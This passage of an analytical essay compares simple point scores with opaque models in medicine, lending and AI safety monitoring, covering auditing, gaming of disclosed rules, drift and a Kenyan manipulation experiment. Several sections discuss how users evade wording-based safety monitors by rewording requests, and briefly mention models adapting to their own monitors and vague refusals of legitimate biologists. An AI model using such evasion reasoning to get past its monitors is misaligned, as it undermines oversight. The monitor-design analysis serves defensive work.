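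Kaur and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for quick readers by writing some wrong answers that looked plausible on the graphs. The practitioners who took it also had less at stake than a doctor deciding whether to send patients home. In the pneumonia project, people with medical knowledge noticed a claim that contradicted what they knew. The practitioners knew about machine learning, and they often had to set aside their assumptions about income to answer the questions.

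Shortening a rule may not help people judge how accurate it is. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

The evidence modestly favours auditing a rule over rechecking its decisions one at a time. The support for auditing comes mainly from reports of successful audits, and researchers are less likely to write about an audit that missed something. The evidence against relying on case-by-case checks comes from randomised experiments, though most used lay people or students. An operator could make either kind of check more reliable by planting known mistakes and counting how many its reviewers find.

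### Why hospitals use simple scores

Point scores are routine in medicine. The British health service uses an updated version of NEWS as its standard early-warning score for adults in hospital. Doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to help decide which patients with an irregular heartbeat should take blood thinners, and emergency departments use the HEART score to sort patients with chest pain. Profitlich and Sonntag (2019), in *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*, counted 42 medical scoring systems listed on Wikipedia.

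Zhu and colleagues note that hospitals still use several intensive-care scores from the 1980s and 1990s. But they know of no intensive-care unit that has adopted OASIS+, a set of opaque models that use the same inputs as OASIS and are mostly more accurate than the older scores. They say this is because opaque models are hard to troubleshoot and use. However, they were promoting a readable alternative, and old scores have other advantages, such as familiarity and a place in existing procedures.

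Institutions do adopt opaque systems when they are convenient. Staff at some hospitals already see the Epic Deterioration Index on their screens, although it was less accurate than NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison. US courts widely use the COMPAS reoffending score. Rudin says that three readable rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She points out that a company can charge for each COMPAS prediction, while nobody has an obvious way to make money from the rules.

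Simple scores reduce data-entry errors even if nobody checks the result, because there is less to enter. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of its surveys will contain at least one error. At the same rate, about 5% of cards with five inputs would contain one. Rudin says that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes changed bail decisions. A short card also makes it easier to see which factors the score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

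Showing people how a model works may not make them much more willing to use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bikes would be rented from a scheme in a given hour. Half of the groups saw graphs of a readable model's six inputs. A slightly larger share of people chose to use the model when they saw the graphs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a clear effect on their choice.

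Adjusting the model's predictions didn't always make them worse. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Clinicians may therefore be more willing to use a score they can override, and will sometimes improve on it. But the apartment experiments suggest that many overrides make predictions worse.

Wide use of a score doesn't show that it improves outcomes. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare hospitals or patients with and without the score. A high AUC isn't enough, because a nurse also has to see the score, a doctor has to respond, and the treatment has to work. An easy-to-use score may still lack evidence that it helps patients. Profitlich and Sonntag, for example, built a web page on which doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin could generate RiskSLIM cards from kidney-transplant records. Clinicians were still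 testing whether it was useful, and the paper has no results for patients.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

In lending, the law gives readable scores another advantage. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender has to identify the main factors that lowered an applicant's score, and can't just say that the score was too low.

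A scorecard makes this fairly easy because it adds up separate points. The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable methods. A lender can pick out the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Here is an invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
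|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Debt compared with income | 15 | 35 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | 26 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 25 points on payment record, 20 on debt and 14 on length of history. Compared with those who just passed, the losses are 20, 7 and 16. If the lender gives two reasons, payment record comes first either way, but the second reason is debt under the first comparison and length of history under the second. Both letters would be accurate, so even with a fully visible score, the reasons given for a refusal depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

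Lenders with complex models have the same duty, since the Act makes no exception for them. They usually have to estimate how much each input contributed, and Rudin objects that such explanations can misdescribe the model. A readable model such as the explainable boosting machine in Schwartz and colleagues' study avoids this problem, because each input's contribution is part of the calculation.

How useful a reason is depends on the factor it names. An applicant who never missed a payment can dispute a bad payment record, and one with high debts can pay some of them off. An applicant whose credit history is too short can do little but wait. The reasons don't include how many points the applicant lacked, so someone may fix the stated problem and still be refused.

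### What would a safety monitor have to show?

A refused user needs a specific reason, something like what a lender gives in a letter denying credit. A stock reference to safety policy, like those Weidener and colleagues received, gives a biologist nothing to dispute. If the refusal said "We refused this because it asks how to increase a toxin's yield", she could reply that the protein isn't a toxin. She doesn't need to know the points or the threshold to do that, but the stated reason must have actually affected the verdict, and someone must be able to reverse the verdict.

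An outside auditor needs the whole rule and the written definition of each condition. The pneumonia case suggests the auditor also needs to know where the training labels came from and what happened to the cases behind them. If a language model decides which conditions a message meets, the auditor has to test those decisions on messages that people have labelled independently, including messages the monitor let through. Otherwise the auditor may approve a sensible rule without noticing that the language model regularly misses threats. The auditor also needs enough time to look past the first plausible answer, which Kaur and colleagues' participants mostly didn't do.

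The developer's own reviewers need a different arrangement because they see a stream of individual messages. The third apartment experiment suggests showing them each message and asking for their own judgement before revealing the card. The screen could then highlight the words behind each tick and warn the reviewer if the message is unlike those in the training data. Because this takes longer than pressing "agree", a developer with thousands of flags a day could use the full procedure on a random sample and on appeals, and check how often the reviewers' first judgements differ from the monitor's verdicts.

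## Are simple scores easier to game?

Giving a specific reason for a refusal helps honest users dispute mistakes, but it also shows dishonest users what to change. A readable score is easier to game than a hidden one if some of its inputs are easy to fake. In a field experiment in Kenya, disclosing the rule raised an ordinary score's error by 23%, and designing the score to account for gaming cut that increase roughly in half. Disclosure would probably hurt safety monitors more than lenders, because rewording a message takes almost no effort.

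### When faking pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a contest with two moves. An institution publishes its rule. Each person then compares their real inputs, x, with other inputs they could present, x′, and switches if

gain from the better verdict > cost of changing x to x′

People who already get a good verdict don't change their inputs. The institution wants to judge everyone's original inputs correctly, so it needs a rule that still works after people have changed their inputs in response to it.

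Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with more books do better at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody will read. Suppose the school wants children whose homes had at least 100 books to begin with, and parents will buy up to 50 books to get a place. The school can then require 150. A family with 100 books buys 50 more and gets in, while a family with 90 would need 60 and gives up. The school admits the right children, but every family that started with 100 to 149 books has to buy more to qualify.

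Hardt and colleagues proved that an algorithm can efficiently find nearly optimal rules for a broad class of cost functions that includes this one. For arbitrary cost functions, the problem is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change improves, unless a whole class of search problems thought to be hard can also be solved quickly.

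A short card largely avoids this difficulty. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 patterns, so there are only 65,536 possible rules for giving each pattern a yes or no. If the designer knows how hard it would be for people to change from one pattern to another, a computer can try every rule.

### A loan card with four conditions

Suppose a lender's scorecard has four conditions, and getting the loan is worth $100 to each applicant. Two of the conditions, two years in the same job and a year without a missed payment, would cost more than $100 to fake. The other two are $500 in savings and a certificate from a budgeting course. An applicant can meet these for $60 each, by borrowing the savings for a month and clicking through the course. In the lender's records from before anyone knew the rule, all four conditions were correlated with repayment.

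These are invented figures for 1,000 applicants.

| What the applicant really has | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Both hard-to-fake facts | 300 | 270 |
| One hard-to-fake fact and both easy ones | 100 | 80 |
| One hard-to-fake fact and one easy one | 200 | 140 |
| One hard-to-fake fact only | 150 | 45 |
| Both easy facts only | 50 | 30 |
| One easy fact only | 100 | 20 |
| None | 100 | 10 |

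The lender could use any of three cards. The figures show the share of right decisions.

| Card | Nobody fakes | Everyone fakes when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each fact, pass at 2 | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| Two points for hard-to-fake facts, one for easy ones, pass at 4 | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Ignore the easy facts, pass with either of the others | 72.5% | 72.5% |

With equal points, anyone who has one fact can pay $60 to fake a second and pass. With the weighted card, an applicant who has only a steady job would have to fake both of the easy facts for $120, which is more than the loan is worth. Giving less weight to the inputs that are cheap to fake therefore improves accuracy by 11 percentage points when people game the card.

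The weighted card loses nine points of accuracy when no applicants respond to it. It rejects honest applicants with one fact of each kind, although 70% of them would repay. If applicants do respond, those 200 people each have to spend $60 on a fact that changes nothing about them, or $12,000 in all.

Dropping the easy-to-fake facts altogether does worse under gaming than the weighted card, because even a fakeable fact carries some information. The lender could also keep equal points and raise the pass mark to 3. After gaming, this would admit the same people as the weighted card, but some applicants with both hard-to-fake facts would have to fake an easy one to pass.

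### Paying people to fool an app

The loan example assumes that the lender knows how hard each behavior is to fake and that it is equally hard for everyone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this difficulty. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including calls, texts and battery charging. The app imitated those that many Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a small loan.

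In the first stage, the researchers randomly paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. They assumed that each extra action costs more effort than the last, so that

extra actions = payment per action / cost parameter

The cost parameter was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. At these values, paying one cent per action produces about 29 extra texts, two extra calls made or one extra call received. Simple counts were easier to change than more complicated behaviours, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day. This is a drawback for scorecards because simple counts are also the easiest inputs to explain.

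In the second stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from their phone use that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used an ordinary rule, fitted to normal behaviour, or a gaming-aware rule, fitted to the behaviour they expected once people tried to beat it. They also randomly varied whether people saw only the target characteristic or also saw the rule and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

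The disclosed rules resembled short scorecards. None had more than three inputs, and the researchers rounded the coefficients because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. A payment of 0.3 shillings per text became "3 Ksh per 10 text messages sent" (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The gaming-aware rule added slightly less for each call (0.54 cents) and subtracted much less for each text sent (0.11 cents). It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were slightly harder to manipulate.

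The next table shows the typical error in dollars, with all targets combined. The error is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Normal behaviour, no reward | Reward, rule hidden | Reward, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Gaming-aware | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

On normal behaviour, a rule designed to anticipate gaming had an error eight cents, or about 2%, larger than the ordinary rule's. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When people could see the rule they were scored by, the gaming-aware rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's. The disclosed gaming-aware rule still had a 9.3% larger error than the ordinary rule had when hidden.

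Much of the damage came from some people gaming the score more than others. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the designer could subtract 20 from each total without losing accuracy. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so a high score could come from a high income or from skill at raising the score.

The evidence that the gaming-aware rule is more accurate is stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases error, although the rule's lead wasn't statistically significant for the income target alone. The appendix repeats the comparison using only people whom the researchers had never paid to change the behaviours in the rule they faced. In that group, the gaming-aware rule still did better after disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the ordinary rule, but disclosure no longer increased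 the error of either rule. The group was smaller, and its results when the rules were hidden were noisy, particularly for the ordinary rule.

The experiment also didn't compare simple scores with complex ones, since every rule was short. Phone use predicted the targets poorly, explaining only about 3% of the differences in income. A score with better inputs could lose more accuracy to gaming.

Designers who can't run such an experiment may be able to estimate the costs by asking people to guess them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff in Kenya, to guess how much others would change various behaviours for money. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in a simulation where the target was income, a rule based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs gave. When the target was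 intelligence, using the guesses made practically no difference.

### Borrowed credit histories

Some American borrowers have raised their credit scores by paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account. A cardholder can add an "authorised user", who may use the account but doesn't owe its debts, and the account's whole record then appears in that person's credit file. From 2007, companies sold authorised-user status to people with poor or short credit records, who never received a card.

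Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, simulated the best case for someone who pays to be added to another person's credit account. They added an old account with a $15,000 limit and a perfect record to 232,467 real credit files and recalculated each score. The average gain was 6.9 points on a scale where 50 is the middle of the population. For people with at most two accounts of their own, the average score rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to the next risk band, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did.

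The researchers then rebuilt the scoring model without any authorised-user accounts. A standard measure of how well the model separated good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. On these figures, dropping the fakeable input barely reduces accuracy on average, unlike in the loan example. But credit scores fell by about five points for authorised users with few accounts of their own, and the input improved predictions more for people with little credit history than for most others.

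US rules also require lenders to consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse as an authorised user, and credit files generally don't show which authorised users are spouses. FICO chose to give authorised-user accounts less weight in its score, while VantageScore, a competing score, ignores them.

Borrowed credit histories can mislead lenders even when nobody intends to cheat. Money (2026) reports on research at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison into young adults whose relatives had added them to their credit cards, which raised the young adults' scores by about 30 points. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than people who had started with the same score without such help. The gap was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points for those with the longest borrowed histories.

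### Lending around 620

A visible cutoff can also change how lenders behave. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied US subprime mortgages around a FICO score of 620. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2009) describes a rule of thumb that called for caution below that score. Investors who bought pools of mortgages followed it, so a lender could sell a loan at 621 more easily than one at 619. Borrowers just above and just below 620 should be almost equally risky, but those just above it defaulted more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to pass the risk to investors.

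Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, agree that lenders checked borrowers differently on the two sides of such cutoffs but dispute the reason. They found this difference even at cutoffs where the chance of selling the loan didn't change. In their account, lenders adopted the cutoffs because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines specified when to check borrowers more closely. Defaults would then jump above the cutoff because borrowers there got less scrutiny, whether or not lenders planned to sell the loans. Defenders of the first explanation replied that this analysis wrongly mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to those two agencies.

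On either explanation, the score was only one part of the decision, and people put less effort into the other parts once a borrower passed. The same could happen in a safety team that studies every message scoring 5 but only glances at those scoring 4.

### Diagnoses and transplants

Doctors and insurers can also influence the inputs to the scores that affect them. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. The payment formula mostly adds up weights for age, sex and diagnoses. An insurer can earn more by searching old charts for conditions to record, even if no member becomes sicker. But some of those conditions are real and a doctor forgot to record them, so a rising score doesn't by itself prove gaming.

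Transplant queues create a different problem, because a treatment can raise a patient's priority. Since 2018, US heart patients who depend on a balloon pump in the aorta have generally qualified for the second-highest of six priority levels. Doctors began using the pumps much more often after the change. Some of those patients may have needed a pump anyway, but a doctor who uses one to move a patient up the queue exposes that patient to medical risk.

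The US liver transplant waiting list became harder to game when its designers replaced one simple rule with another. Before 2002, being in intensive care could raise a patient's priority. The new score relied on blood tests, which a hospital can't change by moving a patient into intensive care.

### Does secrecy help?

Gaming does no harm if the easiest way to improve the score is to improve what it measures. Björkegren and colleagues mention exams, which make students study, in an earlier version of their paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023). Similarly, a borrower who starts paying on time to improve a score is probably becoming a safer borrower, while one who takes out a loan to fill a savings account isn't. Restricting a score to inputs that encourage real improvement can make it less accurate, since a designer may have to give up good predictors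 that don't cause the outcome.

Secrecy is the usual alternative to disclosure, and in the main Kenyan comparison it worked for a while. People who didn't know the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But they had only a week, and only a few dollars were at stake. Björkegren and colleagues also recount a press report of a fraudster who spent months testing an African lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its secret rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Hardt and colleagues also argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions they produce. Short rules are especially vulnerable because there is less to infer.

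The Kenyan figures suggest that publishing a gaming-aware rule gives a smaller average error than keeping an ordinary rule secret only if people would know the secret rule more than about 40% of the time. Keeping the gaming-aware rule secret does at least as well as either option, with an error of $3.71 while it stays hidden and $4.13 if it leaks. The risk of a leak is therefore a good reason to design rules with gaming in mind, but publishing them has to be justified by other benefits, such as letting people challenge the verdicts.

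Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it whenever it stops working. Retraining also helps when lending practice changes, but it can leave the designer always reacting to gaming that has already happened. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the retrained rule never settled. Retraining put a large weight on an easily faked input, removed most of that weight once people faked it, then restored the weight when the faking stopped. In a simulation based on their Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For the intelligence target, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

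A short list of inputs has a clear advantage because someone can verify each one. A lender can ask for a payslip and a bank statement, but it can't ask for documents to support a thousand phone measurements. It also doesn't need to check everyone. In the loan example, faking one fact brings a net gain of $40 if undetected. If a caught applicant loses the $100 loan and pays a $400 penalty, randomly checking more than 8% of applicants makes faking unprofitable on average.

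### Rewording a message

Anyone can rewrite a sentence in seconds, see the new verdict and try again, whereas borrowers can't easily change their incomes. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, the cost of moving from x to x′ is close to zero, so a condition that depends on wording offers little protection once people know about it. The word-based classifiers described earlier missed about three quarters of attacks from unfamiliar sources, even though nobody had used the classifiers' weights to write those attacks.

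Features are harder to game when changing them would defeat the message's purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing a link to malicious software would do this. Their gaming-aware classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the researchers' estimates of how hard it was to change features were partly wrong.

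The scam card from the first section has both kinds of condition. A scammer can drop the deadline and the claim of official authority, though the message may then frighten fewer people. The request for money or personal details has to stay, because without it the scam earns nothing. Dropping the deadline and the claim of authority lowers a message's score from 7 to 4, which lets it through.

The service could respond by flagging messages that score 4, but then it would also flag a gym's message that says, "Please pay this month's fee or we will suspend your membership," because it asks for payment and threatens a penalty. Giving more weight to the request for payment wouldn't solve this, because harmless businesses ask for payment too. That request is the hardest condition for a scammer to avoid, but it does little to distinguish scams from bills, so making the score harder to game this way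 would cause more false alarms.

Even if a scammer can't avoid asking for money, the request counts towards the score only if the feature extractor detects it. The designer therefore has to estimate how hard it is to get the request past the extractor. This may be far easier than giving up the request.

Developers could measure how hard each condition is to evade, much as the Kenyan researchers did. They could pay testers to get harmless stand-in messages past one condition at a time, record how long it takes, and give less weight to conditions that testers get past in a minute. This kind of testing is harder with an opaque classifier, which has no list of conditions.

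Verification helps less here than in lending, where a payslip can confirm an applicant's income. Most of a monitor's inputs come from the message, and no document can confirm what its author intends. Developers can still verify facts about the account, such as whether the user works at a research hospital, as Anthropic does when it gives some biology professionals more permissive safeguards. Developers can also close accounts that repeatedly probe the monitor, which makes each attempt more expensive.

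Determined adversaries also defeat opaque monitors, so a fair comparison treats both kinds of monitor as imperfect. The comparison here covers only gaming by users, because an AI model that adapts to its own monitor creates further difficulties.

### Publishing the rule or showing it to auditors

A developer can show the full rule only to outside auditors and ask them to keep the details confidential. Attackers would then have to work out the rule from its verdicts, but the auditors could still catch an absurd weight, like the one that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia model.

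Showing the rule only to auditors does less for users. They have to trust the auditors, who may be few and may not know the field in which a refusal was mistaken. Thousands of biologists reading a published rule would probably find faults that five auditors missed.

If the developer tells each refused user which condition their message met, users can pool those answers and soon have the full list. The developer can still withhold the points and the threshold, but with four conditions there isn't much left to guess. A short rule with useful explanations is therefore almost public, and its designer should test it as if it were public.

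Publishing a monitor's rule makes the most sense when avoiding its conditions also removes the danger. Suppose a monitor blocks requests for the quantities needed to make a toxin. A user who reads the rule and asks only how the toxin affects cells has dropped the dangerous part of the request. If the monitor instead looks for particular words, the user can reword the dangerous request, and publishing the word list mainly helps the people it was meant to stop.

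The case for publishing a rule also depends on how much harm gaming could do. A messaging service that guesses wrong about gaming might let through some extra scams for a few days before it can change the rule. The developer of a monitor that guards against biological weapons may not get a second chance, so it has a stronger case for showing the detailed rule only to auditors. It could still publish a plain description of what the monitor refuses and the false positive rates that the auditors have confirmed for legitimate researchers.

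## How do simple scores age?

Simple scores don't reliably last longer than complex models. In a nine-year comparison at US veterans' hospitals, regressions lost their calibration faster than random forests and neural networks. A short list of inputs can make it easier to find out why a score has gone wrong, and usually makes the score easier to fix. But someone has to notice the problem first, which depends mostly on whether anyone keeps comparing the score with actual outcomes.

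### Different applicants or different risks

Drift is a loss of performance caused by changes in the world since the model was fitted. It can happen even when no one is trying to manipulate the score.

Suppose 10% of borrowers with 30 points on a lender's card default. In a recession, more people with low totals apply for loans. If 10% of those with 30 points still default, only the mix of applicants has changed. The lender will reject more people, but the card's prediction for each total is still right. If 15% now default, the same inputs go with a higher risk than before, and the card understates that risk.

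A change in the mix of cases is harmless only if the score is about right for every kind of case, and scores from short cards often aren't. The mammogram card described earlier gives a 61-year-old the same score as a 90-year-old. If the patients over 60 become older on average, their real risk may rise while their scores stay the same. A model that follows age more closely would adjust their scores.

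### The population stability index

Lenders watch for changes in the mix with the population stability index. They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of applicants now with its share when they fitted the card:

index = sum over bands of (share now − old share) × ln(share now / old share)

Here is an invented example with three bands.

| Score band | Old share | Share now | Contribution |
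|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| **Index** | | | **0.130** |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a serious shift, so this lender would investigate.

The index is useful because a lender can calculate it immediately, whereas defaults take months or years to appear. It needs only the scores, so it also works for an opaque model. A short card makes it easier to find the cause of a change because, unlike a guard model, it has a list of conditions to check. The operator of the scam card can count how often messages meet each of its four conditions. If "threatens a penalty" has gone from 4% of messages to 9%, someone can read a few of those messages to find out why.

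But the index doesn't measure outcomes. If the default rate doubled in every band and the shares stayed the same, the index would be zero.

A scorecard can start to understate risk when lenders stop collecting information it never included, much as they checked mortgage borrowers just above a score of 620 less carefully. Suppose a lender used to phone every applicant's employer. Of 100 applicants with the same score, 80 had secure jobs and a 4% risk of default, and 20 had insecure jobs and a 24% risk. The lender turned the 20 away, so the scorecard was built on data in which this score meant a 4% risk. If the lender then plans to sell its loans and stops phoning employers, it lends to all 100, and 8% default.

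A complex model fitted to the same records would make the same mistake, because the records don't include the phone calls. Using a simple score doesn't make the problem visible either. Once the defaults come in, the lender can correct the predicted risk from 4% to 8%, but it has to start phoning again to separate the 20 risky borrowers from the other 80, because no change to the points will do that.

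### Kidney injury at veterans' hospitals

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) compares how different kinds of model age. The researchers used common regression and machine learning methods to fit seven models to admissions from 2003 at veterans' hospitals across the US. Each model predicted whether a patient would develop a kidney injury in hospital. The researchers then tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

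All seven models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but their predicted risks became too high. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have predicted about a quarter too many injuries. A doctor who acts on any predicted risk above 10% would then be treating some patients whose real risk was about 8%.

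The overprediction grew over time for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked this growth mainly to the falling injury rate. The differences between methods appeared when the relationship between the inputs and the injury changed.

A similar comparison, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), trained models on 2006 admissions to predict deaths and tested them on the following seven years. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports on both outcomes and concludes that regressions need more frequent checks and updates. But one regression for predicting deaths, which penalised large coefficients, drifted about as little as the random forest, so a readable formula doesn't necessarily age quickly. Neither comparison tested short whole-number scorecards,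 which are coarser than any of these regressions.

The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* takes nearly the opposite view, that logistic regression often stays well calibrated when conditions change. It cites a study of hospital readmissions that measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. In later periods, the slope stayed close to 1 for logistic regression but fell to between 0.88 and 0.93 for the tree-based models.

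The two findings partly concern different errors. A model that doubles everyone's odds still has a slope of 1, even though all its predictions are too high. A regression could therefore do well in the readmissions study and badly in Davis and colleagues' comparison. The review also cites a regression for dialysis patients with a slope as far off as 1.57. On this evidence, simplicity alone is not enough to predict how long a model will last.

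### A heart-surgery score that stayed the same

The original EuroSCORE, from 1999, estimated the risk of dying after heart surgery. *EuroSCORE II* describes the simplest version of the original as a sum of fixed points for each risk factor. A later logistic version was based on the same patients.

*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* tested the logistic version on 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

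| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Both kinds of drift contributed. Surgeons were operating on older patients and doing fewer simple bypass operations, so the average prediction rose. Patients with any given set of risk factors had also become less likely to die. By the end, the score predicted about 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so checking only how well it ranked patients would not have revealed the problem.

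The error could mislead people who use the score to judge hospitals. Suppose that in 2011 a hospital's patients had an average predicted risk of 7.6% and 4% of them died. The hospital's death rate would seem to be about half what was expected, but the average hospital with the same predicted risk had a death rate of only 2.8%.

Researchers could measure this drift because the formula was public and surgeons had recorded the outcomes in a national database. Neither condition requires a short score, so researchers could have measured an opaque model's drift just as clearly if anyone could run it on the same database.

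Simplicity helped more with the repair. Multiplying everyone's odds by about 0.35 would lower a predicted risk of 7.6% to 2.8%, and a risk of 20% to about 8%. On a point score, this changes only the table that gives the risk for each total, so nobody has to learn new points.

A single correction isn't enough, however, because the effects of the risk factors changed by different amounts. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the effect of an urgent operation had stayed fairly stable, while poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta were now associated with less risk than in the old model. Because each factor has its own coefficient, a surgeon can see which ones have changed and consider whether better techniques explain the change.

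The score was easy to repair, but its replacement, EuroSCORE II, didn't arrive until 2012, thirteen years after the original. *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* reports that EuroSCORE II used data from 22,381 patients at 154 centres in 43 countries. It may be ageing too. *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality* notes that its data come from 2010 and that several studies have found it unreliable for some groups of patients.

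### The sepsis score nobody could read

Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

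This wasn't necessarily drift, because nobody had shown that the model ever worked better at Michigan. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Results at other hospitals also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

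The model was a logistic regression, the same kind of simple formula that often lies behind a point score, but it was opaque because Epic kept it secret. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), it may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's output partly reflected those suspicions. If Epic had published the list of inputs, a doctor might have spotted this problem before any hospital installed the model.

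The staff at Michigan did notice a more sudden failure. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospital switched the model off after nurses complained about the number of alerts. The hospital's account, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the rise was reasonable, because the remaining patients were sicker. A score that missed two thirds of cases without producing extra alerts wouldn't have prompted the same complaints.

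Epic's second version uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems. The new one did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. In this case, the more complex model was also easier to keep suited to its hospital, but Epic had changed too much at once to tell whether the trees or the tuning mattered more. Even after tuning, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

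Complex models can also decay badly. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial sepsis models using public hospital records. The AUC of a neural network with the same inputs as Epic's model fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes the decline to changes in the inputs, especially the hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes in 2015, though the decline had apparently begun before then.

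Someone watching a short card would have a good chance of catching a change like that, because a condition based on an old code would stop applying to anyone. This could matter a lot in practice, since *Validation is not enough* found that missing or late data was more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patients were. A card with five inputs has fewer that can break than a model with a hundred, but it relies more heavily on each one, and losing a single input could ruin it.

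### Longer inputs

A safety monitor's conditions can change suddenly when the developer lets users submit longer documents. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts and on conversations, and also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the share of cyberattack requests that each classifier missed and the share of harmless security conversations it flagged.

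| Classifier | Short prompts missed | Very long prompts missed | Conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
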